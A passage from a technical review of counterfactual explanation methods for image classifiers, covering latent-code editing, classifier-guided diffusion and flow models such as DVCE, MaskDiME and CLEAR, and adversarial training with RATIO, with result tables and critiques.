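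Theobald and colleagues therefore trained the classifier $C$ on the codes themselves and minimised

$$\ell\big(C(z'),\,t\big) + \lambda\, d(z, z').$$

The boundary then became smoother, and the classifier stayed uncertain about ambiguous digits. A single latent classifier turned a 6 into a convincing 3 with the same stroke width, but the 1 it made from the 5 still had artefacts. The full method, Clarity, combines an ensemble of such classifiers. The search is also up to ten times faster, because the gradient no longer passes through the decoder.

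Clarity doesn't explain the original classifier, and Theobald and colleagues state that it can't be used to debug an external one. The latent classifier may use different features, and it can't use any detail that the encoder discards. If a hospital used Clarity as its actual classifier, the explanation would concern the right model. Even then, the search scores the code $z'$ rather than the finished picture, and encoding that picture again could give a slightly different code and a different classification.

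### Editing the embeddings of a foundation model

Many classifiers now work on latent codes. A foundation model such as CLIP, a large network trained for general use, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. A linear probe then classifies the picture by a weighted sum of those numbers. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) presents DiDAE, a method that edits the embedding directly.

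CLIP supplies the embedding $z$, and a diffusion model run in reverse turns the photograph into a noise image that keeps other details, such as background and texture. DiDAE then splits the embedding into separate directions $v_k$. It can fit these to known attributes or, without labels, take the directions in which the embeddings vary most. For a probe with weights $w$, it moves the embedding along one direction by

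$$\delta_k = -2\,\frac{w^{\top} z}{w^{\top} v_k}\, v_k.$$

The new score is $w^{\top}(z + \delta_k) = -w^{\top} z$, so the score changes sign but keeps its magnitude. The diffusion model turns the edited embedding and the noise image back into a picture. DiDAE needs no gradient search, and each direction gives its own counterfactual.

The formula reverses the probe's score along almost any direction, including those the probe hardly uses. For these, $w^{\top} v_k$ is close to zero and the step becomes very large. The length of the step is therefore more informative than the fact that the answer changed. Bender and Morik acknowledge that some edits leave the region the decoder can handle, and that running the diffusion model in reverse may lose detail.

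DiDAE was tested on classifiers for blond hair whose training photographs linked hair colour to gender in 98% of cases. An edit counted as successful if it changed the answers of both the classifier and a second classifier trained from scratch to imitate it. DiDAE was compared with DiME, ACE, FastDiME and SCE, which are all diffusion methods. That family now also includes flow-matching models.

| Method | Success on ResNet-18 | Success on CLIP probe | Pictures per second |
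|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 20.0% | 10.5% | 0.01 |
| ACE | 26.5% | 11.5% | 0.01 |
| FastDiME | 12.0% | 11.5% | 1.25 |
| SCE | 92.0% | not applicable | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 42.0% | 49.0% | 12.04 |

DiDAE is by far the fastest and does best on the CLIP probe. Bender and Morik write that SCE "slightly outperforms" it on the ResNet-18, but SCE's success rate there is more than twice DiDAE's. To explain the ResNet, DiDAE must first fit a linear probe that imitates it, so it shares Clarity's weakness that the edit follows a substitute for the classifier. DiDAE's 49% on the CLIP probe is also lower than the formula suggests, since every edited embedding reverses the probe's score. The failures must come from decoding the embedding into a picture or from the second classifier disagreeing.

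Bender and Morik also used the pictures to correct the classifiers. They kept counterfactuals that changed the classifier's answer without changing the hair, gave them their original labels, and added them to the training data. Average accuracy across the four combinations of hair colour and gender rose from 55.0% to 72.3% for the CLIP probe and from 74.3% to 78.3% for the ResNet-18. The best competing correction method on the ResNet-18 reached 77.5%. On synthetic pictures of squares, the ResNet-18 improved more, from 51.1% to 91.9%, but there the foundation model had been trained to output the four factors that defined each picture.

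The retraining shows that the pictures are useful, but it is weaker evidence that they explain the classifier. Photographs with a different gender and the same hair label would probably help any classifier with this bias, even if they were made without using its decision boundary.

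## Guiding diffusion and flow models with a classifier

A diffusion model generates a picture in many small steps, and a classifier can influence each of them, whereas a GAN or an autoencoder turns a code into a picture in a single step. To make a counterfactual, a method adds some noise to the photograph and has the diffusion model remove it while the classifier's gradient pushes the emerging picture towards the target class. Most recent counterfactual methods use this procedure or a close variant.

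### Adding noise and removing it under guidance

Let $n$ count the noise steps, from 0 for the clean photograph $x$ to $N$ for pure noise. The noisy picture at step $n$ is

$$x_n = \sqrt{a_n}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_n}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $a_n$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $n$ grows. A little noise hides fur and skin texture, more noise hides the shape of an ear, and at step $N$ nothing of the photograph is left. The starting step therefore sets how much of the picture the model can redraw.

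A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_n, n)$ learns to predict the noise in a noisy picture. From this prediction the model calculates a mean $\mu_n$ and a variance $\Sigma_n$, and draws the slightly cleaner picture $x_{n-1}$ from the normal distribution they define. Guidance shifts the mean:

$$x_{n-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_n + \Sigma_n g_n,\; \Sigma_n\big), \qquad g_n = \nabla_{x_n} \log p(t \mid x_n).$$

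Here $p(t \mid x_n)$ is the classifier's probability for the target class $t$. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) takes this formula from Dhariwal and Nichol.

The shift follows from Bayes' rule. The next picture should be likely under the diffusion model and likely to belong to class $t$, so the rule multiplies the two probabilities. If a straight line with slope $g_n$ approximates the classifier's log-probability, the product is a normal density times $\exp(g_n^{\top} x_{n-1})$. Completing the square gives another normal density with the same variance and a mean of $\mu_n + \Sigma_n g_n$. The approximation works only if the log-probability has little curvature, which Augustin and colleagues concede is hard to verify once a method adds further terms.

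### Why an ordinary classifier steers badly

The formula applies the classifier to a noisy picture, but an ordinary classifier has been trained only on clean ones. A noisy picture lies in the empty region that Freiesleben described, so the gradient may lead to an adversarial pattern. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a separate classifier on noisy pictures. That works for generating images, but someone who wants an explanation wants to understand the existing classifier, not a replacement.

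A method can instead show the classifier an estimate of the clean picture. Solving the first equation for $x$, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise, gives

$$\hat{x}_n = \frac{x_n - \sqrt{1-a_n}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_n, n)}{\sqrt{a_n}}.$$

This takes only one run of the network. However, many photographs could have produced the same noisy picture, and the estimate is roughly their average, so it is blurry when there is a lot of noise.

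DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie presented in 2022, avoids the blur by fully denoising the picture before it computes each gradient. As *MaskDiME* describes it, DiME runs the unguided diffusion model from the current noisy picture to a clean one. It then computes a loss with three terms: the classification loss, a perceptual loss that compares the new picture with the original through another network's features, and the pixel difference between the two. Since $x_n$ contains $\sqrt{a_n}\,x$, DiME divides the gradient for the clean picture by $\sqrt{a_n}$ and applies the result to the noisy one. If the pictures don't reach the target class, DiME tries again with a larger weight on the classification loss.

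The repeated denoising takes a lot of computation. Starting at step 60, DiME needs about $60 + 59 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}830$ denoising steps, which agrees with Oueslati and colleagues' figure of around 1,800. Starting at step 120 would take about four times as many.

On CelebA faces, 97.2% of DiME's smile edits changed the classifier's prediction. When Sobieski and colleagues ran DiME on their three pairs of ImageNet classes, the classifier assigned none of the edited pictures to the target class. Poorly chosen settings may partly explain this, but clean pictures evidently don't guarantee useful gradients.

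### A late start and a distance term

Augustin and colleagues use the one-step estimate $\hat{x}_n$, which takes less compute, in their method, DVCE. Augustin and Hein had objected in 2020 to generators that impose the changes. DVCE reflects this concern by using a diffusion model that has no class labels, so every feature of the target class should have to come from the classifier.

DVCE starts halfway, at step 100 of 200, so that much of the original survives the noise. Starting at a quarter of the way leaves less room for change. In one example, a Siamese cat then reached a confidence of only 0.76 as an Egyptian cat, compared with 0.99 from the halfway point. The method also penalises the distance $d$ between $\hat{x}_n$ and the original, measured as the sum of absolute pixel differences, which favours changes to few pixels. The guided mean is

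$$\mu_n + \Sigma_n \,\|\mu_n\| \left( C_c\, \frac{g_n}{\|g_n\|} \;-\; C_d\, \frac{\nabla d}{\|\nabla d\|} \right).$$

Dividing each gradient by its length stops a classifier with unusually large or small gradients from upsetting the balance, so the weights $C_c = 0.1$ and $C_d = 0.15$ could stay the same for all images and classifiers. Blended Diffusion, an earlier editing method, lacks this step. When changing a weasel into a guinea pig, it reached confidences from 0.05 to 0.97 across six settings, while DVCE reached 1.00 with its standard setting.

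On a robust classifier, DVCE's images had an FID of 17.6, compared with 25.6 for images made by searching directly over pixels, but DVCE's images were further from the originals. In a small user study, participants found meaningful features of the target class in 62.0% of DVCE's images.

### The cone, and why DVCE needs a second classifier

DVCE failed on ordinary classifiers. With a Swin transformer, a modern network without robust training, it raised the classifier's confidence that a ladybird was a weevil to 0.99 but hardly changed the picture. The classifier received denoised estimates, so noise in its input can't have been the whole problem. Even on clean pictures, an ordinary classifier's gradient is full of fine patterns, as in a pixel search. A noisy picture also has as many numbers as the photograph, so a diffusion model doesn't rule out directions as xGEMs' 100-number code does.

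A robust classifier's gradients follow visible features much more closely. Simply using them would explain the robust classifier, so Augustin and colleagues combine the two gradients. Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier under study and $w$ that of the robust one. Picture $v$ as an arrow, surrounded by a cone of all the arrows within 30° of it. If $w$ lies inside the cone, DVCE follows $w$. If it lies outside, DVCE starts from $v$ and turns 30° towards $w$, which gives the direction in the cone closest to $w$:

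$$u = \cos 30^\circ\, \frac{v}{\|v\|} + \sin 30^\circ\, \frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}, \qquad w_\perp = w - \frac{\langle w, v\rangle}{\langle v, v\rangle}\, v.$$

The vector $w_\perp$ is the part of the robust gradient perpendicular to $v$. Because $u$ stays within 30° of $v$, a small enough step along it always raises the studied classifier's score for the target class. (The full projection in the paper multiplies $u$ by $\langle u, w\rangle$, which would reverse the direction if the two gradients were more than 120° apart. That should be rare for two classifiers with the same target.)

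Since $\cos 30^\circ \approx 0.87$ and $\sin 30^\circ = 0.5$, the step points mainly along the studied classifier's gradient. But that gradient consists largely of patterns people can't see, so most of the visible change probably comes from the robust classifier's smaller part. Tests with other angles support this, since the pictures often showed no features of the target class at 15° or less, where the robust part is at most 0.26, but all of them showed such features at 30° and above. Augustin and colleagues chose 30° to stay close to the classifier they wanted to explain.

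Farid and colleagues found that the robust model confounds the pictures, which leaves it unclear which classifier they explain. When Augustin and colleagues replaced that model with two other robust networks, the pictures changed about as little as they did with new random noise. The pictures are therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of one network, but all three networks had the same kind of robust training and may share biases.

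The target class "Granny Smith", a kind of apple, provides better evidence for DVCE. The pictures for the robust classifier itself contained text, a misleading cue from its training photographs. The pictures for two ordinary networks, the Swin transformer and ConvNeXt, contained no text, even though the same robust classifier was also used to make them. So the studied classifier can keep out a feature that the robust one tends to produce. It is less clear whether it can add a visible feature that the robust one does not use, because the studied classifier's own gradient hardly produces visible changes.

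DVCE revealed faults in ordinary networks. For the target class "bee", the pictures for both networks showed flowers but no bee. The flowers may have come from the robust classifier, but the ordinary networks used them as evidence for "bee".

### Filtering with the diffusion model's own classifier

DVCE needs a robust classifier trained on similar data, which a user may not have. Farid and colleagues removed this requirement in 2023 with LDCE, which runs diffusion on an autoencoder's codes. Compression alone doesn't prevent adversarial changes. Searching the codes directly with the classifier's gradient produced only imperceptible changes, and adding the diffusion model made them more meaningful.

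To filter out the remaining noise, they use a diffusion model that can predict with or without a class label. For a code $z$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\nabla_z \log p(t \mid z) = \nabla_z \log p(z \mid t) - \nabla_z \log p(z).$$

The difference between the two predictions therefore acts as the gradient of a classifier implicit in the diffusion model. LDCE divides the code into patches and, in each patch, measures the angle between this gradient and the studied classifier's gradient. If the angle exceeds a threshold, LDCE sets the studied classifier's gradient to zero in that patch. Farid and colleagues call this consensus guidance.

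Unlike the cone, the filter doesn't add anything from a second classifier to the push. But it can still delete evidence, such as snow added to a picture of a husky, if the diffusion model doesn't associate the snow with wolves.

*MaskDiME* collects results for a ResNet-50 on zebras and horses, where LDCE reached the target class in 88.0% of cases and DVCE in 57.8%. LDCE's FID was much worse, at 84.2 compared with 33.1 for DVCE.

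### Using the classifier's labels or building the classifier in

LeapFactual, from October 2025, needs no gradient from the classifier. It uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns how fast and in which direction to move from noise to data. Let $s$ run from 0 for noise to 1 for data. On the straight path from a noise code $z_0$ to an image code $z_1$,

$$z_s = (1-s)\,z_0 + s\,z_1,$$

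and the velocity is $z_1 - z_0$. Cao and colleagues train a network to predict this velocity from the current code, the time $s$ and the class that the classifier gave to the image.

To make a counterfactual, LeapFactual first runs the flow backwards, conditioned on the current class. This removes the class information and leaves the rest, such as the handwriting style of a digit. It then runs the flow forwards, conditioned on the target class. A complete round trip would replace all the class information at once, so the method takes many small "leaps" and reclassifies the image after each one. It can stop when the classifier predicts the target class.

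LeapFactual needs only labels, so a person could provide them instead of a classifier. Cao and colleagues simulated this by having CLIP label faces as smiling or not. After 5 leaps, 70.6% of the faces had the target label, and after 20, 99.3% did. On handwritten digits, LeapFactual's success rate was 98.7%, compared with 82.8% for a search over the same autoencoder's codes.

As with ExplainGAN's sorted images, the drawback is that labels contain little information about how a classifier decides. Two classifiers that label the training images identically produce the same flow and can differ only in when they make the method stop.

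Cao and colleagues argue that a picture just across the classifier's boundary may not look like the true target class, so they include an optional step that runs the flow forwards slightly further than backwards to add more features of that class. They tested pictures made with and without this step as extra training data for a galaxy classifier that had learned from a fifth of the available images. Ordinary counterfactuals lowered its accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while the strengthened ones raised it to 82.4%. The strengthened pictures are better training data because they correct for the classifier's mistakes, but they are worse explanations because they hide those mistakes from a user who wants to find them.

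C-VCE, which Oueslati and colleagues presented in July 2026, builds the classifier into the diffusion model. The middle of its denoising network predicts named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", and the rest of the network uses them to predict the noise. A user changes a concept from 0 to 1, and the network denoises accordingly. To strengthen the effect, C-VCE exaggerates the difference between the prediction with the changed concept $c'$ and the prediction without it:

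$$\epsilon^{(w)} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_n, n, c') - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_n, n, \varnothing).$$

The empty set means the network uses the concepts it infers itself, and $w$ is 3 in the main experiments. A gradient marks the region that matters for the concept, and the method pulls everything outside that region back towards the original. The source of this gradient is unclear, because the abstract describes the classifier as part of the generator, but the overview figure shows the gradient coming from an external classifier.

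On CelebA smiles, C-VCE changed an external classifier's answer in 97.9% of cases, compared with 99.8% for a latent version of DVCE, and its average pixel change was 31% smaller. A more revealing test was adding beards to women, a combination that is rare in the training photographs. The latent DVCE succeeded in 74.8% of cases and C-VCE in 1.3%. Oueslati and colleagues regard this as respect for the data and attribute it to the correlations C-VCE has learned. It is a serious limitation for someone examining a classifier, because if the classifier responds to beards on anyone, C-VCE will rarely produce the picture of a bearded woman that would show this.

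### Masks, fixed noise and conflicting directions

Three methods from 2026, all from the Technical University of Denmark, keep the classifier's gradient but confine it to a small region. MaskDiME, from February, replaces DiME's full denoising with the one-step estimate. At each step it selects a mask of the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest, covering 5% of the picture for smiles and 10% for age. The guided diffusion proceeds inside this mask, while the rest of the picture is replaced with the original photograph plus the right amount of noise for that step. A second mask, usually half the size, limits the changes in the clean picture that the classifier sees.

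Tests on CelebA smiles show the effect of each part of MaskDiME. The one-step estimate alone changed the classifier's answer in 55.2% of cases, with an FID of 95.76. Making the gradient eight times stronger raised the success rate to 100%, but the FID was still 15.94 and the images had visible artefacts. Adding the masks lowered the FID to 0.71. MaskDiME is also over 30 times as fast as DiME.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) keeps the noise at a fixed level instead of removing it gradually, mixing 60% of the photograph with 40% noise. A separately trained network predicts a clean picture in one step, and the classifier's gradient then corrects the noisy picture. This cycle repeats up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. Once the method has started to edit a region, that region stays editable even when the mask moves, so that a half-finished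 smile, for example, doesn't disappear.

The noise level matters here, as the starting step does in DVCE. On CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA, raising the noise from 20% to 80% increased FiRe's success rate on smile edits from 87.3% to 99.9%, but it also raised the FID from 1.98 to 12.6. FiRe makes 1,000 CelebA pictures in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. This comparison excludes the time spent training the clean-picture network, which took 20.4 hours on four graphics cards for CelebA.

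CLEAR, from October, moves the process to latent codes and uses a flow model. Its starting point is the idea that the classifier and the generator may pull in opposite directions. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, split the classifier's push $u$ into a part $u_\parallel$ along the flow's velocity $v$ and a part $u_\perp$ perpendicular to it. If the push points against the flow, they weaken the parallel part:

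$$\hat{u} = u_\perp + (1-\beta)\,u_\parallel, \qquad \beta = \min\big(1,\, -2\cos(u, v)\big).$$

At an angle of 105° this removes about half of the opposing part, and at 120° or more it removes all of it. CLEAR also caps the classifier's push at the size of the velocity. It uses a Grad-CAM map to select the editable region and restores the original pixels everywhere else at the end, so the autoencoder can't blur the background.

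DVCE's cone keeps the step close to the classifier's gradient, while CLEAR reverses this by removing the part of the guidance that opposes the generator's velocity. This may prevent broken pictures, but it is a weak defence against adversarial patterns, because the velocity is a single direction in a code of about 4,000 numbers and CLEAR keeps everything perpendicular to it.

The scores in the table are for CelebA-HQ with the same DenseNet-121 classifier. Each cell gives the FID, followed by the share of pictures that reached the target class.

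| Method | What restricts the edit | What the classifier supplies | Smile | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeapFactual | A flow between class-specific codes | Labels for training and for stopping | not tested | not tested |
| MaskDiME | A diffusion model and two moving masks | Gradients for the push and the masks | 2.51; 99.4% | 4.43; 99.6% |
| C-VCE | Learned concepts and a mask | Built-in concept predictions and a gradient for the mask | not tested | not tested |
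| FiRe | A fixed noise level, two masks and early stopping | Gradients for the push and the masks, and the stopping point | 1.98; 99.9% | 3.02; 99.9% |
| CLEAR | A latent flow and a moving mask | A gradient for the push and a Grad-CAM map | 2.18; 99.6% | 4.11; 100.0% |

DiME scored 18.1 and 97.0% on the same smile task, so results have improved a lot since 2022. Zeng and colleagues report the best FID for CLEAR on both tasks, but their comparison leaves out FiRe, which does better on both. CLEAR has the advantage of using publicly available models without further training. It runs 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME on CelebA-HQ, but the speed tests for FiRe used the smaller CelebA pictures, so they don't show whether CLEAR or FiRe is faster.

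As with RCSB, much of the improvement in FID may come from leaving most of the photograph unchanged. The masks can also hide any cue outside them, and the researchers choose how much of the image can be edited for each task. CLEAR allows 5% for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet, then widens the region slightly.

The classifier's gradient can still add faint patterns inside the masks, and none of the three methods uses a robust classifier to suppress them. The success rates of over 99% in the table may therefore be partly due to changes that people cannot see.

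## Training the classifier so that its own gradients give meaningful changes

The diffusion methods leave the classifier unchanged and try to filter its gradient or confine its effects. Another approach uses no generator and instead trains the classifier so that tiny pixel changes fool it less easily. The search then runs over raw pixels, as it did for Szegedy and colleagues, whose networks lacked this robustness.

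### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the classifier's average loss on the training photographs. Adversarial training lowers its loss on the worst image near each photograph:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(z),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ is the correct class of the photograph $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the training radius. The maximum looks for the image $z$ within that radius that the current network handles worst. The minimum adjusts the weights so that even this image gets the correct class. Nobody can solve the maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it:

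1. Starting from the photograph, the computer takes a few gradient steps that raise the loss, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the radius.
2. The network receives the altered image with the photograph's original label, and the computer adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

A linear classifier shows why this discourages reliance on faint patterns. Take two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the score $w^{\top}x$. The worst change of length $\epsilon$ points straight against the weights, so the margin in the worst case is

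$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} y\,w^{\top}(x+\delta) = y\,w^{\top}x - \epsilon\|w\|_2.$$

Suppose the classifier puts a weight $c$ on a single pattern, and the images of each class lie a distance $a$ from the boundary along that pattern. If a perturbation can shift an image by up to $\epsilon$ along the pattern, the worst-case margin is $c(a - \epsilon)$. When $a$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, increasing the weight lowers this margin, so training removes the weight. A faint haze can easily be that small, but a visible change to an object rarely is. Deep networks aren't linear, so the example only roughly shows which patterns the training favors.

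Researchers developed adversarial training as a defence and did not expect it to be useful for explanation. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, credit Tsipras and colleagues with discovering in 2019 that the gradients of robust classifiers follow features that people recognise. In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues used a robust classifier as a crude image generator by repeatedly following its gradient towards a chosen class. Both groups found that a large enough change towards a class tends to show features of that class. Augustin and colleagues point out that the changed image is then no longer an adversarial example, because its true class has changed or become ambiguous.

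Like adversarially trained classifiers, those that average their answers over many noisy copies of an image also show the effect, a finding that Srinivas and colleagues attribute to Kaur and colleagues. Ganz and colleagues showed that, conversely, training a classifier's gradients to look meaningful can make it more robust.

### RATIO adds unrelated images

Adversarial training covers only the immediate surroundings of the training photographs. Elsewhere the classifier may be highly confident about images that show none of its classes, and a counterfactual search could end at one of them. In 2020 Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second term for unrelated images. They called the method RATIO, for Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution:

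$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon_i} \ell\big(f_\theta(z),\, y\big)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{unrelated}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon_o} \ell\big(f_\theta(z),\, u\big)\Big]$$

The target $u$ gives each of the $K$ classes the same probability, $1/K$. For each unrelated picture, training finds the nearby image that makes the classifier most confident, and the second term trains the classifier to be unsure about that nearby image. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the unrelated pictures came from 80 Million Tiny Images. For restricted ImageNet, the version with nine broad classes, they were photographs from the remaining ImageNet classes.

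The counterfactual search has a fixed budget $\epsilon$. With $p_t$ for the trained classifier's probability for the target class, it looks for

$$x^{(t)} = \arg\max_{z \in [0,1]^n,\; \|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon} p_t(z)$$

Augustin and colleagues run this search for 500 gradient steps. Unlike Wachter and colleagues' search, it keeps raising the confidence within the budget after the answer changes. The pictures therefore show what the classifier has learned as typical of a class, and may change more than the new answer requires. Augustin and colleagues show each example at several budgets, from 0.5 to 3 on the small images.

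A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 32 by 32 image, shifts each value by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps, and a change of length 3 shifts each value by about 13.8. Restricted ImageNet images have 49 times as many values, and Augustin and colleagues multiplied all distances by seven, which keeps the change per value the same.

Training used radii of 0.25 and 0.5 around the photographs and 1 around the unrelated pictures. The largest counterfactual budget is six or twelve times the radius used around the photographs. The training objective doesn't require features of the target class to appear at that distance, so whether they do has to be tested experimentally.

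### What robustness costs in accuracy

Each table cell gives the accuracy on unaltered test images, followed by the robust accuracy, both in per cent. Robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly after an attack of length 0.5, or 3.5 for restricted ImageNet. The small training radius is half the length of the test attack, and the large one equals it. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

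| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial, small radius | Adversarial, large radius | RATIO, small radius | RATIO, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2; 0.0 | 94.0; 65.0 | 90.8; 70.4 | 93.5; 70.5 | 91.1; 73.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5; 0.0 | 75.8; 37.3 | 70.6; 43.2 | 74.4; 42.4 | 69.2; 45.6 |
| SVHN | 97.3; 0.9 | 96.7; 63.0 | 94.4; 68.1 | 96.8; 64.8 | 94.3; 68.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 96.6; 0.0 | 95.5; 36.7 | 93.5; 47.7 | 95.5; 43.0 | 93.9; 49.2 |

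Augustin and colleagues recommend the small radius. On CIFAR-10 it raises robust accuracy from 0% to 70.5% but lowers ordinary accuracy from 96.2% to 93.5%, which increases mistakes from 3.8 to 6.5 per hundred pictures. On CIFAR-100 ordinary accuracy falls from 81.5% to 74.4%. These results are from 2020, so they don't show what the best robust classifiers achieve today.

The paper also states that RATIO retains higher accuracy than adversarial training. This holds when RATIO uses the small radius and adversarial training uses the large one. When both use the small radius, adversarial training is slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but RATIO has higher robust accuracy.

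RATIO makes a larger difference on unrelated images. Augustin and colleagues measured how often a classifier is more confident on a CIFAR-10 test image than on an unrelated image, where guessing would give 50%. With unaltered images, the figure was 94.2% for ordinary training, 88.9% for adversarial training at the large radius and 95.0% for RATIO at the small radius. When they altered each unrelated image by a length of up to 1 to make the classifier as confident as possible, the figures fell to 1.6%, 57.4% and 84.3%, respectively.

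Training also takes much longer. Before each weight update on CIFAR-10, the computer takes 7 gradient steps on each photograph and 20 to 40 on each unrelated picture.

The loss of accuracy grows with the difficulty of the task. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 57.5% for the robust ResNet-50 that Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues used for their counterfactuals in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022). In their work on DVCE, Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that robust models can't compete on accuracy and call having to use them a significant restriction. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), which introduced the diffusion method ACE, argues on principle that researchers must be able to explain a classifier whatever its characteristics.

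That objection is decisive for a hospital that already uses an ordinary classifier. It matters less to someone still choosing a classifier, who can decide whether readable counterfactuals are worth losing a few points of accuracy.

### What RATIO's pictures show

On CIFAR-10, the search added pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and trucks, and antlers for deer. Features of the target class began to appear at a distance of about 1. Augustin and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, without a realism score or a user study.

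They also chose starting pictures that every classifier in the comparison had misclassified, and moved them towards either the true class or the wrongly predicted one. In both cases the picture already resembles the target class to some degree. A blurry dog might become a clearer dog, for example, which is easier than changing a well-classified ship into a frog.

Robust accuracy alone doesn't seem to determine how good the counterfactuals are. On house numbers, adversarial training at the small radius gave distorted digits, while RATIO gave cleaner ones with almost the same robust accuracy (63.0% and 64.8%). ACET, an older method, makes only the unrelated images adversarial and uses the ordinary photographs unaltered. Its robust accuracy on house numbers was 28.8%, yet its digits looked better than those from adversarial training at the small radius. Training the classifier to give low confidence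 on meaningless images therefore seems to help. On CIFAR-10 the difference was slight, and adversarial training at the large radius did about as well as RATIO.

The choice of unrelated images can also make the changes worse. On CIFAR-100, most of the failures involved the classes "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man", for which the search produced meaningless distortions. Augustin and colleagues suspect that the unrelated images partly caused this, because many of them show people and RATIO had trained the classifier to be unsure about them. The classifier therefore learns which changes are meaningful from both the labelled photographs and the images that researchers choose as unrelated.

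On restricted ImageNet, the pictures showed features of the target class but often looked synthetic because the features were misaligned. In some pictures the features lay like a transparent layer over the original photograph, and others contained several dog heads. Augustin and colleagues attribute this to Euclidean distance, which favours many small changes over a few large ones, and suggest using a measure that would keep changes more local.

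In one kind of failure, a person could appear in the image when the search turned unrelated pictures into "fish". The training photographs of fish often show the angler holding the catch, so the classifier had probably learned to treat people as evidence of fish. Such an image is useful for understanding the classifier, even though it would look strange to a user who expected only a fish.

### Sparser changes

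Boreiko and colleagues looked for a better distance. They compared three members of one family,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $p = 2$ is Euclidean distance and $p = 1$ adds up the absolute changes. Suppose the gradient at value $i$ is $g_i$. Apart from the limits on brightness, the change that raises the target class's score most for a given budget satisfies

$$|\delta_i| \propto |g_i|^{1/(p-1)}.$$

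With $p = 2$, a pixel value whose gradient is ten times as large changes ten times as much. With $p = 1.5$, it changes a hundred times as much, so the change concentrates where the classifier is most sensitive. As $p$ approaches 1, this ratio grows without limit, until only the most sensitive values change. In their pictures, $p = 2$ altered the background as well as the object, and $p = 1$ turned single pixels garish colours. They chose $p = 1.5$ as a compromise.

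The usual attack algorithms need a quick way to pull an image back inside the budget, and none exists for $p = 1.5$. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. In each round, it finds the best image within the budget for the current gradient and moves the existing image part of the way towards it. A mixture of two images within the budget is also within the budget, so the result never has to be pulled back.

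Eighteen machine-learning researchers compared the three distances on 94 examples from the robust ImageNet classifier. For each property they could select any number of the pictures:

| Property | $p = 1$ | $p = 1.5$ | $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Shows meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

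The new distance made the changes subtler and slightly more realistic, but no more meaningful. Participants still found only 38.2% of the pictures made with it realistic, so robust training evidently improves meaning more than realism.

### From a strange picture to a tested fault

Boreiko and colleagues used the counterfactuals to find faults in the classifier. When the target class was "Granny Smith", the images repeatedly contained text-like marks. The team checked the 1,300 training photographs of the class and found watermarks on 90, including 53 from the picture agency iStockphoto. They then added the iStockphoto watermark to the test images and measured precision, the share of images the classifier labels "Granny Smith" that actually show one.

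| Classifier | Precision without watermark | Precision with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (ordinary, trained on far more images) | 90.3% | 68.3% |

The test gives stronger evidence than a convincing picture because it changes the suspected cue directly and measures the response. It also partly answers the objection that a robust classifier's counterfactuals explain only that classifier, since a counterfactual from the robust network suggested a fault that the test then confirmed in two ordinary networks. But the method can't find cues that only the ordinary networks use, because the robust network's pictures wouldn't show them.

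The result also casts some doubt on an inference from DVCE, whose "Granny Smith" pictures for two ordinary networks contained no text. Those networks may ignore watermarks, but other ordinary networks respond to them, so DVCE may have failed to show a cue that the two networks use.

Another fault appeared when the search started from a photograph of a coral reef. The search for "tiger shark" produced a shark, but the search for "white shark" produced only a grid, apparently because many training photographs of white sharks include the bars of a diver's cage. The search revealed this fault without a photograph of a white shark, which a saliency map would have needed. Boreiko and colleagues support the cage explanation with the training photographs, but report no test like the one with the watermark.

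### Why a robust classifier's gradients look meaningful

Adversarial training treats all directions of change alike, whether they alter ears or add noise, so its effect on the gradients is puzzling. Srinivas and colleagues propose that robust classifiers become insensitive mainly to changes that lead off the data manifold.

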